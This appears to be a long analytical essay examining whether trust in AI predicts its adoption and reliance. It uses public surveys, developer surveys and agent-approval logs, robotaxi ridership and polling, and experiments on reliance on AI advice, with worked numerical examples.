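These figures also show that trust predicts use quite strongly among individuals. About 43% of adults use AI and trust its information, and about 8% trust it but never use it. So roughly 85% of those who trust it are users (43 out of 51), compared with about 40% of everyone else, a gap of 45 percentage points. However, about one adult in five uses AI without much trust in its information.

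By the same arithmetic, about two thirds of users trust AI information. The polling company Ipsos seems to have found the reverse. In its *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, two in three people who use AI say they use the tools despite not trusting them.

The Ipsos item is very easy to agree with. It joins two claims, the second of which is true of every respondent because they all use AI. The first is vague enough that anyone who does not always trust AI can agree, which should include every careful user, such as someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but checks its medical advice. To disagree, respondents have to appear to trust AI without reservation. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. In the same survey, most people familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

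Ipsos also reported that only 29% of users said they don't check AI's work because they trust it. This question again combines a habit with a reason for it, so a person who doesn't check because they are in a hurry should say no. Morning Consult asked about behaviour alone in May 2026, for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), and more than a quarter of all adults said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. That is at least a third to a half of users, depending on whether one uses Pew's or Rutgers' estimate of how many people use AI. The Ipsos result is decent evidence that people have reservations about tools they use, but it does not show that most users distrust AI or that distrust makes them careful.

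### Why use can grow without trust

The 45-point gap in AI use between people who trust AI information and people who don't puts a rough limit on how much of the growth in use could come from trust. Suppose the whole gap is causal, so that each person who comes to trust AI information becomes 45 points more likely to use AI. In the AP-NORC polls, the share of Americans who were at least somewhat confident in AI information rose from 35% in 2024 to 50% in 2026, which would add about 7 points of use (0.15 × 0.45 = 0.07). Pew's figure for chatbot use rose by 16 points over a similar period. Trust therefore explains less than half of the growth even with the most favourable trend and reading of the gap, and none of it with Quinnipiac's flat trend.

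The rest has to come from things that raise use among both trusting and distrustful people. If trust had stayed at 50% during 2025, for example, use could have risen from 72% to 85% among people who trust AI information and from 27% to 40% among everyone else. Total use would have grown by the 13 points that NORC recorded, and the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same.

Such a general rise has several plausible causes. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Some use also involves hardly any decision, such as reading the AI summaries in search results, which six in ten adults told Pew they do.

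Expectations about AI's effect on society show the same divergence. In the NORC survey, 66% of daily users thought AI would make society better, compared with 19% of people who never use it. But Americans have become more pessimistic since 2025, even as most surveys show them using AI more.

The link among individuals also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use* covers 607 people who already used ChatGPT. Trust predicted their intention to use it with a coefficient of 0.71, but the coefficient for their actual frequency of use was only 0.22. The model explained half of the variation in intentions and about a tenth of the variation in use. Studies that measure only intentions will overstate the importance of trust, because respondents easily give consistent answers to two questions about attitudes. Age and education do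 not fully explain the link with use. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 adults, the coefficient for frequency of use was 0.31 after adjusting for age, education and experience with the internet.

### Which comes first

Panel studies, which interview the same people more than once, can help to separate the effect of trust on use from the effect of use on trust. The usual method is a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form it has two equations:

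use in wave 2 = a × (use in wave 1) + b × (trust in wave 1)

trust in wave 2 = c × (trust in wave 1) + d × (use in wave 1)

If b is positive, people with more trust later used AI more than others who started with the same level of use. If d is positive, heavier users later trusted AI more than others who started with the same level of trust. Both b and d can be positive at once.

The best evidence of this kind that trust precedes use comes from outside the United States. *A longitudinal model of continued acceptance of conversational artificial intelligence* (Ng, 2024), funded by Hong Kong Baptist University, fitted a larger model of this type to a representative two-wave survey. Trust in conversational AI predicted later use, and use predicted later intentions to use it, which supports the second link of the premise. Trust was the only factor whose earlier level did not significantly predict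 its later level, so either people's trust changed a lot between the waves or the survey measured it poorly.

A positive b is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a liking for gadgets could still cause both trust now and use later. Controlling for earlier use removes part of this problem only if people report their use precisely, which they don't. In the Annenberg panel, people's answers about their own use correlated at only 0.66 over four months. Some of the difference between answers is real change and some is probably noise. The noisier the measure of earlier use, the more of its predictive power the model will wrongly attribute to trust.

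There is also evidence that use changes trust, though not always for the better. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who were using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. After their first use, 49% reported that their trust had risen and 17% that it had fallen. After extended use, the figures were 39% and 37%. *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, by Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues, used three waves of interviews with American employees and also found support for the idea that trust develops over time. It examined how trust affects critical thinking about AI, rather than how much people use it.

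Average trust can stay flat while use spreads if experience raises some people's trust and lowers others'. Attitudes can also fade as a tool becomes ordinary. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that among 114 people followed for more than a year, self-rated dependence on AI rose while both positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. The sample is small, and attitudes towards AI are broader than trust in it, but these were changes within the same people, so a change in who answered the survey cannot explain them.

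## Software developers: daily use with low trust in accuracy

Software developers are better placed than most people to use AI without trusting it, because they can usually check its code quickly by reading, running and testing it. Most people who ask a chatbot about history or medicine have no quick way to check the answer, so results for developers may not apply to them.

### Stack Overflow's surveys

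Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023:

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of AI output | View AI tools favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | about 40% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% (new wording) | not comparable | 62% |

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the first three figures for use, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives the fourth. The trust figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Axon's *Developer survey shows trust in AI coding tools is falling* (2025) put trust at 40% in "previous years" and 29% in 2025. The Decoder and Axon probably count different groups of respondents, but both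 show a fall of 10 or 11 points. Tech.co's *Survey* gives the figures for favourable views up to 2025.

The samples are large but not random, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Between 26,004 and 67,237 professional developers a year answered the question about use from 2023 to 2025, according to Our World in Data. The whole survey drew 49,009 responses in 2025 (ADTmag (2026)) and 30,903 in 2026. The question about use covered AI tools in the respondent's "development process" in earlier years, but AI tools or agents in their "role at work" in 2026 (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026)).

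The new trust question is a bigger problem. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions. Most of the remaining 12% or so did not trust it for most work tasks. Stack Overflow combined the first four groups and reported that 87% had some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

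This comparison is wrong. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could say in 2026, without having changed their mind, that they trust output they can verify. The new question also seems to have missed most people who avoid AI. Only 0.5% chose the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI tools, although about 17% of the survey's respondents use none. The 2026 survey therefore cannot show whether trust recovered.

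### Google's surveys disagree about the trend

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from a research programme at Google, is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. TechTarget reports that AI use rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, much as in Stack Overflow's survey. But the share with little or no trust in AI fell from 39% to 30%. Over the same year, the share of Stack Overflow respondents who distrusted AI rose from 31% to 46%, according to TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*.

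The answer scales explain some of the difference in levels. Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report* says that 70% of DORA's respondents had at least some trust in AI and 24% had high trust, which leaves about 46% who trusted it "somewhat". Many of them might have chosen a neutral answer on Stack Overflow's scale. The scales don't explain why trust is trending in opposite directions in the two surveys. One possibility is that developers who like AI have stopped visiting Stack Overflow, which would leave a larger share of sceptics to answer its survey.

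Only one of the two survey series, DORA and Stack Overflow, supports the popular claim that developers are using AI more while trusting it less. Both show that many developers use AI without trusting it. Since 90% of DORA's respondents used AI and 30% had little or no trust in it, at least 20% must have used it despite having little or no trust in it. The same calculation gives at least 25% for Stack Overflow in 2025.

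DORA also asked about reliance. In *How are developers using AI?*, Google described 65% of respondents as "heavily relying" on AI, but that figure includes the 37% who chose "a moderate amount". The other 28% relied on it a lot or a great deal, which is close to the 24% with high trust. Heavy reliance may well follow trust more closely than adoption does, though similar percentages don't show that the same people gave both answers.

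### When distrusted code is worth using

A developer who expects AI to make mistakes can still gain from it. Use pays when

time saved > cost of checking + (chance of an error × chance that checking misses it × cost of a missed error)

The costs on the right are those beyond what the developer's own code would have incurred, since people write bugs too. Trust in accuracy affects only one of these terms, the chance of an error. Here are invented figures, in minutes, for a chart in an internal report and for a change to the code that charges customers:

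| | Chart, quick check | Payment code, quick check | Payment code, thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| Cost of checking | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of an error | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that checking misses it | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Cost of a missed error | 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 3 | 600 | 24 |
| Net gain | 42 | −490 | 6 |

A more distrustful developer might think AI makes errors 40% of the time. Using AI for the chart would then save 39 minutes instead of 42, so this developer will use it there too. For the payment code, even with a thorough check, using AI would lose 18 minutes instead of saving 6, so the developer should write the code by hand. But if automated tests cut the thorough check from 90 minutes to 30, using AI would save 42 minutes, and the developer should use it.

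Distrust should therefore matter most where mistakes are serious and checking is slow. Developers' habits fit this reasonably well. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Some of that gap must come from differences in people's jobs, because many programmers never work on live systems.

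Developers' reasons for sometimes working without AI are better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task by editing files and running commands. Of these users, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The first two reasons match the condition above, but the third is unrelated to accuracy.

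Developers seem to use AI even when the stakes are high. Solidity is a language for blockchain programs, which often control money. In the 2025 survey of Solidity developers, 88% of the 1,095 respondents used AI at least monthly, and 45% distrusted its output, about the same share as in Stack Overflow's survey. They may use AI for tests and documentation and write the sensitive parts themselves.

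Developers can also misjudge the time they save. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, but the trial shows that people may use AI because they wrongly believe it saves them time. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from GitHub Copilot. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Smaller savings would not make developers stop using AI, since even three hours a week is worth saving.

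Employers buy AI tools and can decide how they run, so using them is not always the developer's choice. Garner Health, for instance, set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to approve actions automatically by default for all 550 of its employees. A sceptical developer at such a company can decide how carefully to check the AI's work, but has less say over whether to use it.

### What developers accept and approve

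Logs record developers' behavior rather than their stated opinions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. A tool can be wrong or unhelpful most of the time and still be useful if rejecting a suggestion takes only a glance. For example, if reading each suggestion takes two seconds and a good one saves 20, a developer who rejects seven out of ten spends 20 seconds reading and saves 60.

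Agents require a different kind of decision, because they act as well as suggest. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' behaviour varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.)

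Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users who turn off permission prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests users were paying attention. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The experienced group also excludes users who gave up on the tool early, so the comparison may exaggerate how much any one person changed.

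Approval prompts are a poor measure of how carefully users check an AI agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, many people evidently stop reading prompts after the first few dozen.

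Knowledge of the task also goes with more delegation. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) and used its model to rate each user's expertise. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Yet in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, experienced developers were less likely than beginners to trust AI highly (2.5% against 6.1%). The two studies covered different people, and years in the job are not the same as knowledge of a particular task. Even so, the results together give some reason to doubt that the people who report the most trust delegate the most.

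### How much AI-written code people review

On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, developers submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before merging them into a project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. This sounds alarming, but human code often goes without review too. The fairer comparison is within projects that received both kinds:

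| Same projects | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviews by AI only | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |

On these figures, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing AI-written code as human-written code, but about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. The records also leave out any checking a developer does before submitting an agent's code.

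Reviewers seem to concentrate on riskier changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates hardly varied by type. The median project merged almost nothing without review, so a minority of projects probably account for much of the unreviewed code that Duma and colleagues found.

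Reviewers may also spend more effort on AI-written code when they do look at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because developers give agents easier tasks.

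### Checking or abstaining

Distrust does not stop most developers from using AI. It may lead some to use it less, since 71% of daily users in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. It is harder to establish whether distrust makes developers check AI output more.

The most direct support comes from experiments described in *AIDev* (2026), in which developers who knew that AI had written a piece of code searched and validated more. But developers can know that AI wrote the code without distrusting it. Review on GitHub is also ambiguous because, as *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, open-source projects increasingly allow AI assistance on condition that a human is involved and accountable. A reviewer may therefore be following a rule rather than acting on personal distrust.

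The survey by Wu and colleagues is a closer test of whether trust predicts reliance, because they asked the same people about their worries and their habits. It gives the idea little support. About 52% of respondents carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, which was not a significant difference. Developers who were more concerned about risks were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but not more likely to use safeguards.

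Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who did not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The sample is small and not random, the answers are self-reported, and worry about security is different from distrust of accuracy. Even so, when developers say in a survey that they distrust AI, that is not good evidence that they check its work.

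## Robotaxis: fear in surveys and growth in paid rides

A developer who distrusts AI can check its code before running it, but a passenger in a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, can check very little. Anyone who takes the ride relies on the car completely, and a mistake could injure them. Adoption and reliance are therefore almost the same thing here, and distrust ought to keep more people away than it does with chatbots. Robotaxi companies also count their paid rides, so researchers don't have to depend on self-reported use.

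### Fear of self-driving cars since 2018

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. The table shows their answers alongside the weekly figure closest in date for paid rides from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Trust | Waymo's paid rides a week |
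|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | none |
| Early 2021 | 54% | 14% | few |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | few |
| Early 2023 | 68% | 9% | few |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 50,000 (May) |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 200,000 (February) |

The survey figures come from Fortune (2018), AAA Oregon/Idaho (2021), Kelley Blue Book, KQAK (2023), *AAA Survey finds Drivers remain Anxious about Autonomous Vehicles* (AAA Oregon/Idaho) and *AAA* (KQAK). The ride figures come from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) and *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S.* (CNBC).

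Trust rose by 4 points between the last two surveys, and rides quadrupled over roughly the same period. This loosely fits the premise that trust predicts adoption. However, Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that AAA's 2025 results are based on 888 drivers and have a margin of error of 4.4 points, so chance could account for much of the rise. The longer period fits the premise less well, because more drivers trusted self-driving cars in 2018, when hardly anyone could ride in one, than in 2025.

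Waymo's rides have grown since then, to 450,000 a week in December 2025 by Sacra's count and 500,000 in March 2026. National attitudes have not improved alongside them. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports on a separate annual survey of about 2,000 people. Trust in the two highest levels of automation and comfort with robotaxis both fell over those years, although comfort with driverless trains rose. The robotaxi question described a car that can drive itself anywhere at any time, which is more than Waymo offers. But a confidence index from the market research firm J.D. Power also stayed flat between 2024 and 2026 (Pavlov, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*). And in February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable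 in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

### How a limited fleet hides the effect of trust

Most of the people in these surveys live where they cannot hail a robotaxi, so their fear or enthusiasm cannot affect how many rides they take. Waymo served 14 cities in November 2026. Growth in paid rides therefore does not show that fear makes no difference to robotaxi use.

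Robotaxi services also need only a small share of the public to ride. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, only 9% chose the driverless one, but that share represents more than 20 million adults. Even if each Waymo passenger rode just once a week, 500,000 weekly rides would require only 500,000 people. Willingness is also higher in big cities, where the cars are likely to be. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 31% of people in big cities said they were very likely to try one, compared with 17% of all adults.

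Within a city, the number of rides is the smaller of two quantities:

rides = min(willing people × rides each wants, cars × rides each can provide)

Here is an invented city of one million adults, where each willing person wants one ride a week and each car can provide 125:

| | Willing adults | Rides wanted | Cars | Rides the fleet can provide | Rides taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 200,000 | 400 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
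| Year 2 | 10% | 100,000 | 800 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 3 | 10% | 100,000 | 1,600 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

From the first year to the second, the share of people willing to ride halves, but ridership doubles. Distrust reduces ridership only in the third year, when half of the fleet's capacity goes unused. If willingness had stayed at 20%, people would have taken 200,000 rides that year. In the first two years, the shortage of cars hides the effect of trust, so someone who looked only at those years would think trust was irrelevant.

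Waymo is probably closer to the early years of this example than to the third year. According to Sacra, it had about 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 trips a week in November 2026, or about 18 trips per car per day. If each trip takes 40 minutes, including the drive to the next passenger, the average car is busy for 12 hours a day. The fleet may have spare cars at 4 a.m. but probably has few at 6 p.m. Much of the growth in rides also came from opening new markets, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports.

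Permit restrictions can keep rides at zero regardless of demand. In March 2025 the City of San Francisco let Waymo map the roads around its airport with at most two cars, each with a human driver in control and no public passengers. Many travellers might have wanted a ride, but their trust could not affect the number of rides.

When cars are scarce, researchers would learn more about whether trust affects demand from fares and waiting times than from Waymo's weekly ride total. If half the willing passengers became too afraid to ride, the rest would get a car sooner or pay less for it, even if the number of rides stayed the same.

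### Do riders trust the cars because they have ridden in them?

Comparing riders with non-riders avoids some of these problems. For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, of whom 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. Among riders, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of non-riders. Pew found a similarly wide gap, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders saying they would be very or extremely comfortable.

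Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about 20% of people who are comfortable with self-driving cars have ridden in one, compared with under 3% of the rest. So comfort strongly predicts riding among individuals, as the second link of the premise requires. As with chatbots, though, people may have become comfortable before or after riding.

Some of the gap must come from who rides. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college education. Younger and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars. Living in a city with robotaxi service matters too, because it makes a ride possible and may change attitudes even among people who never take one.

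In J.D. Power's 2024 study, 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of non-riders in the general population. Comparing people in the same cities narrows the gap from 56 points to 42, which is still large. The sample in the five cities with robotaxis was fairly small, at 733 people according to Automotive Dive.

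We can roughly divide those 42 points using the previous year's study, J.D. Power (2023). It found that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, and CBT News reports that another 51% maintained high trust. If about 51% of riders already had high trust before the ride, and 34% of non-riders in the same cities had similar confidence, then about 17 points of the gap came from people who already trusted robotaxis being more likely to ride. The remaining 25 could have come from the ride itself.

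This calculation is rough because it combines data from two years and two different measures, and relies on passengers remembering how much they trusted the car beforehand. Some may have trusted it because of earlier rides, in which case the effect of experience is larger than calculated. Others who gained trust may have already had plenty, in which case the effect is smaller. A better study would offer rides at random, ask people about their trust before their first ride and again afterwards, and compare passengers with similar people who did not ride. Still, the J.D. Power results suggest that people who already trust robotaxis ride first and that riding also builds trust.

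### San Francisco and Los Angeles

Citywide polls include people who don't ride robotaxis, so they can show whether attitudes change across the city as the cars spread. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, found that support for autonomous vehicles among San Franciscans rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29% (GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025)). In July 2025, the most common reason supporters gave was that the cars drive more safely than people, which 30% cited (GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025)).

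GrowSF is sympathetic to the technology, but a San Francisco Chronicle poll described by Mass Transit also found largely positive views. The change is far bigger than any in AAA's national figures over the same period, and it happened in a city where residents see the cars every day. This is probably the best evidence here that familiarity improves attitudes. But people can support robotaxis on their streets without being willing to ride in one, and the cars themselves may have improved between the two polls.

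Los Angeles residents have been slower to accept robotaxis. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, when Waymo was already operating there. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% had recently used a robotaxi and most doubted that the cars were safe. Waymo covers only part of the county, so many residents may seldom see one of its cars. Still, introducing robotaxis to an area evidently isn't enough by itself to make residents accept them.

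### The suspension of Cruise

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether robotaxis may drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

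AAA's figures barely moved after Cruise's crash and suspension, with 9% of drivers trusting self-driving cars both in early 2023 and in 2024. The 13-point jump in fear came before the crash, so the crash cannot explain it. Drivers had reacted more strongly in 2018, when the share who were afraid rose from 63% to 73% in the months around a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona. Perhaps the 2023 crash lowered trust and the suspension restored it, or perhaps most drivers outside San Francisco paid little attention to either.

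Opinion of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco improved by a net 45 points between September 2023 and July 2025. GrowSF attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise. Residents may have felt safer after the state suspended Cruise, which it considered dangerous. But the polls were 22 months apart and covered autonomous vehicles in general, so they cannot separate the effect of the suspension from that of Waymo's driving, or show whether trust in Waymo rose while trust in Cruise fell.

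Regulation directly affected ridership at both companies, but in different directions. Cruise's driverless rides fell to zero because it stopped offering them, regardless of what its passengers thought. Waymo kept its permits and reached 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024. Some of those passengers may have switched from Cruise only because it was no longer available.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and Waymo suspended service. By March, its weekly rides nationwide had nevertheless grown by about 50,000. But Waymo had opened in four more cities in February, so the total could have risen even if some San Franciscans had stopped riding.

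Rules can also increase ridership without making anyone less afraid of robotaxis. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. A law that made the service possible could raise use from zero to thousands of rides a week, because people who were already willing to ride could then do so.

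## Experiments that record both trust and reliance

Researchers can measure trust and reliance in the same person by having them use an AI system, recording what they do, and asking how much they trust it. Robotaxi companies' ride sales don't show how much each passenger trusts the car, and polls about trust in AI usually rely on people's own reports of how they use it. Many researchers have asked people what they intend to do rather than recording what they do, because it is easier.

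### Trust and the intention to use AI

Questionnaire studies of this kind often build on the 1989 technology acceptance model, which originally predicted that people will intend to use a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use. Choung, David and Ross (2022) added trust to the model in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*. They surveyed 312 students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in late 2020 and 640 American adults about smart technologies in general in April 2021.

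Trust predicted intention in both surveys. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on trust scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on intention to use a voice assistant. In the adult survey, the coefficient was 0.42 for trust in what the technology can do and 0.36 for trust in its benevolence and integrity. In the model, trust affects intention only by making the technology seem more useful or by improving people's attitude to using it. Ease of use had larger coefficients (0.63 for students and 0.71 for adults). If these numbers reflect causes, a company might gain more users by making its product easier to use than by increasing trust in it.

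The associations that Choung and colleagues found between trust and intention may not be causal. Each person answered the questions about both in the same questionnaire, and 96% of the students had already used a voice assistant, so their trust may have come from using it. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that another study found support for the reverse path, from usefulness to trust.

National surveys mostly ask about trust in AI in general, which may matter less once people have a specific answer to judge. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, general trust in AI predicted how much people intended to rely on the advice, with a coefficient of 0.227. The coefficient fell to 0.053 after adjustment for people's trust in the advice itself and their views of it, including its quality and safety. General trust could still matter indirectly, by leading people to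 judge each answer more favorably.

### The gap between intention and behaviour

People often fail to do what they intend. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined meta-analyses covering 465 studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later. The average correlation was 0.42. It was 0.22 in the 239 studies that also took past behaviour into account, because some of the behaviour that intentions predict is people continuing to do what they did before.

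The largest coefficient that Choung and colleagues found for trust was also 0.42. If trust affected behaviour only through intention, a rough estimate of the link between trust and behaviour would be 0.18 (0.42 × 0.42), and trust would account for about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

Experiments show a similar gap between intentions and behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran, covers 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the control group but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person exceeded about 75% of the control group in intentions but only about 64% in behaviour.

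The gap between intention and behavior could be narrower for AI, since opening a chatbot takes less effort than the health habits, such as diet and exercise, that make up many of Conner and Norman's examples. But the earlier survey of ChatGPT users offers little evidence of this, because trust predicted their intentions about three times as strongly as their actual use.

### Three measures of reliance

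Experiments on AI advice usually cast the participant as a judge and the AI as an adviser. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants made their decisions in steps, which lets researchers compare a person's answer before the advice with the answer afterwards. Three measures are common:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions with advice

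switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice / first decisions that differed from it

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a trainee doctor classifies 20 X-rays as normal or abnormal, sees an AI's opinion on each, and then decides again. At first, 12 of the trainee's answers match the AI's, and the trainee keeps all of them. Of the eight that differ, the trainee changes three. The final agreement rate is 75% (15 out of 20), but 12 of those 15 answers matched before the trainee saw the AI's opinion. The switch rate is only 38% (3 out of 8).

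Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If a buyer guesses that a house is worth €300,000, an AI tool values it at €400,000, and the buyer settles on €325,000, the weight of advice is 25,000 / 100,000 = 0.25. A buyer who ignored the tool would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, so a high score may reflect over-reliance.

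### An experiment on fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 online participants to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and the system's certainty, and could open two documents of evidence. About two thirds of them also saw a written explanation. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. On average, they used the verdict 55% of the time.

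People who reported more trust in the system used its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use (0.425² = 0.18). Some of the other 82% is probably measurement error, because eight choices give only a rough measure of a person's tendency to rely on AI.

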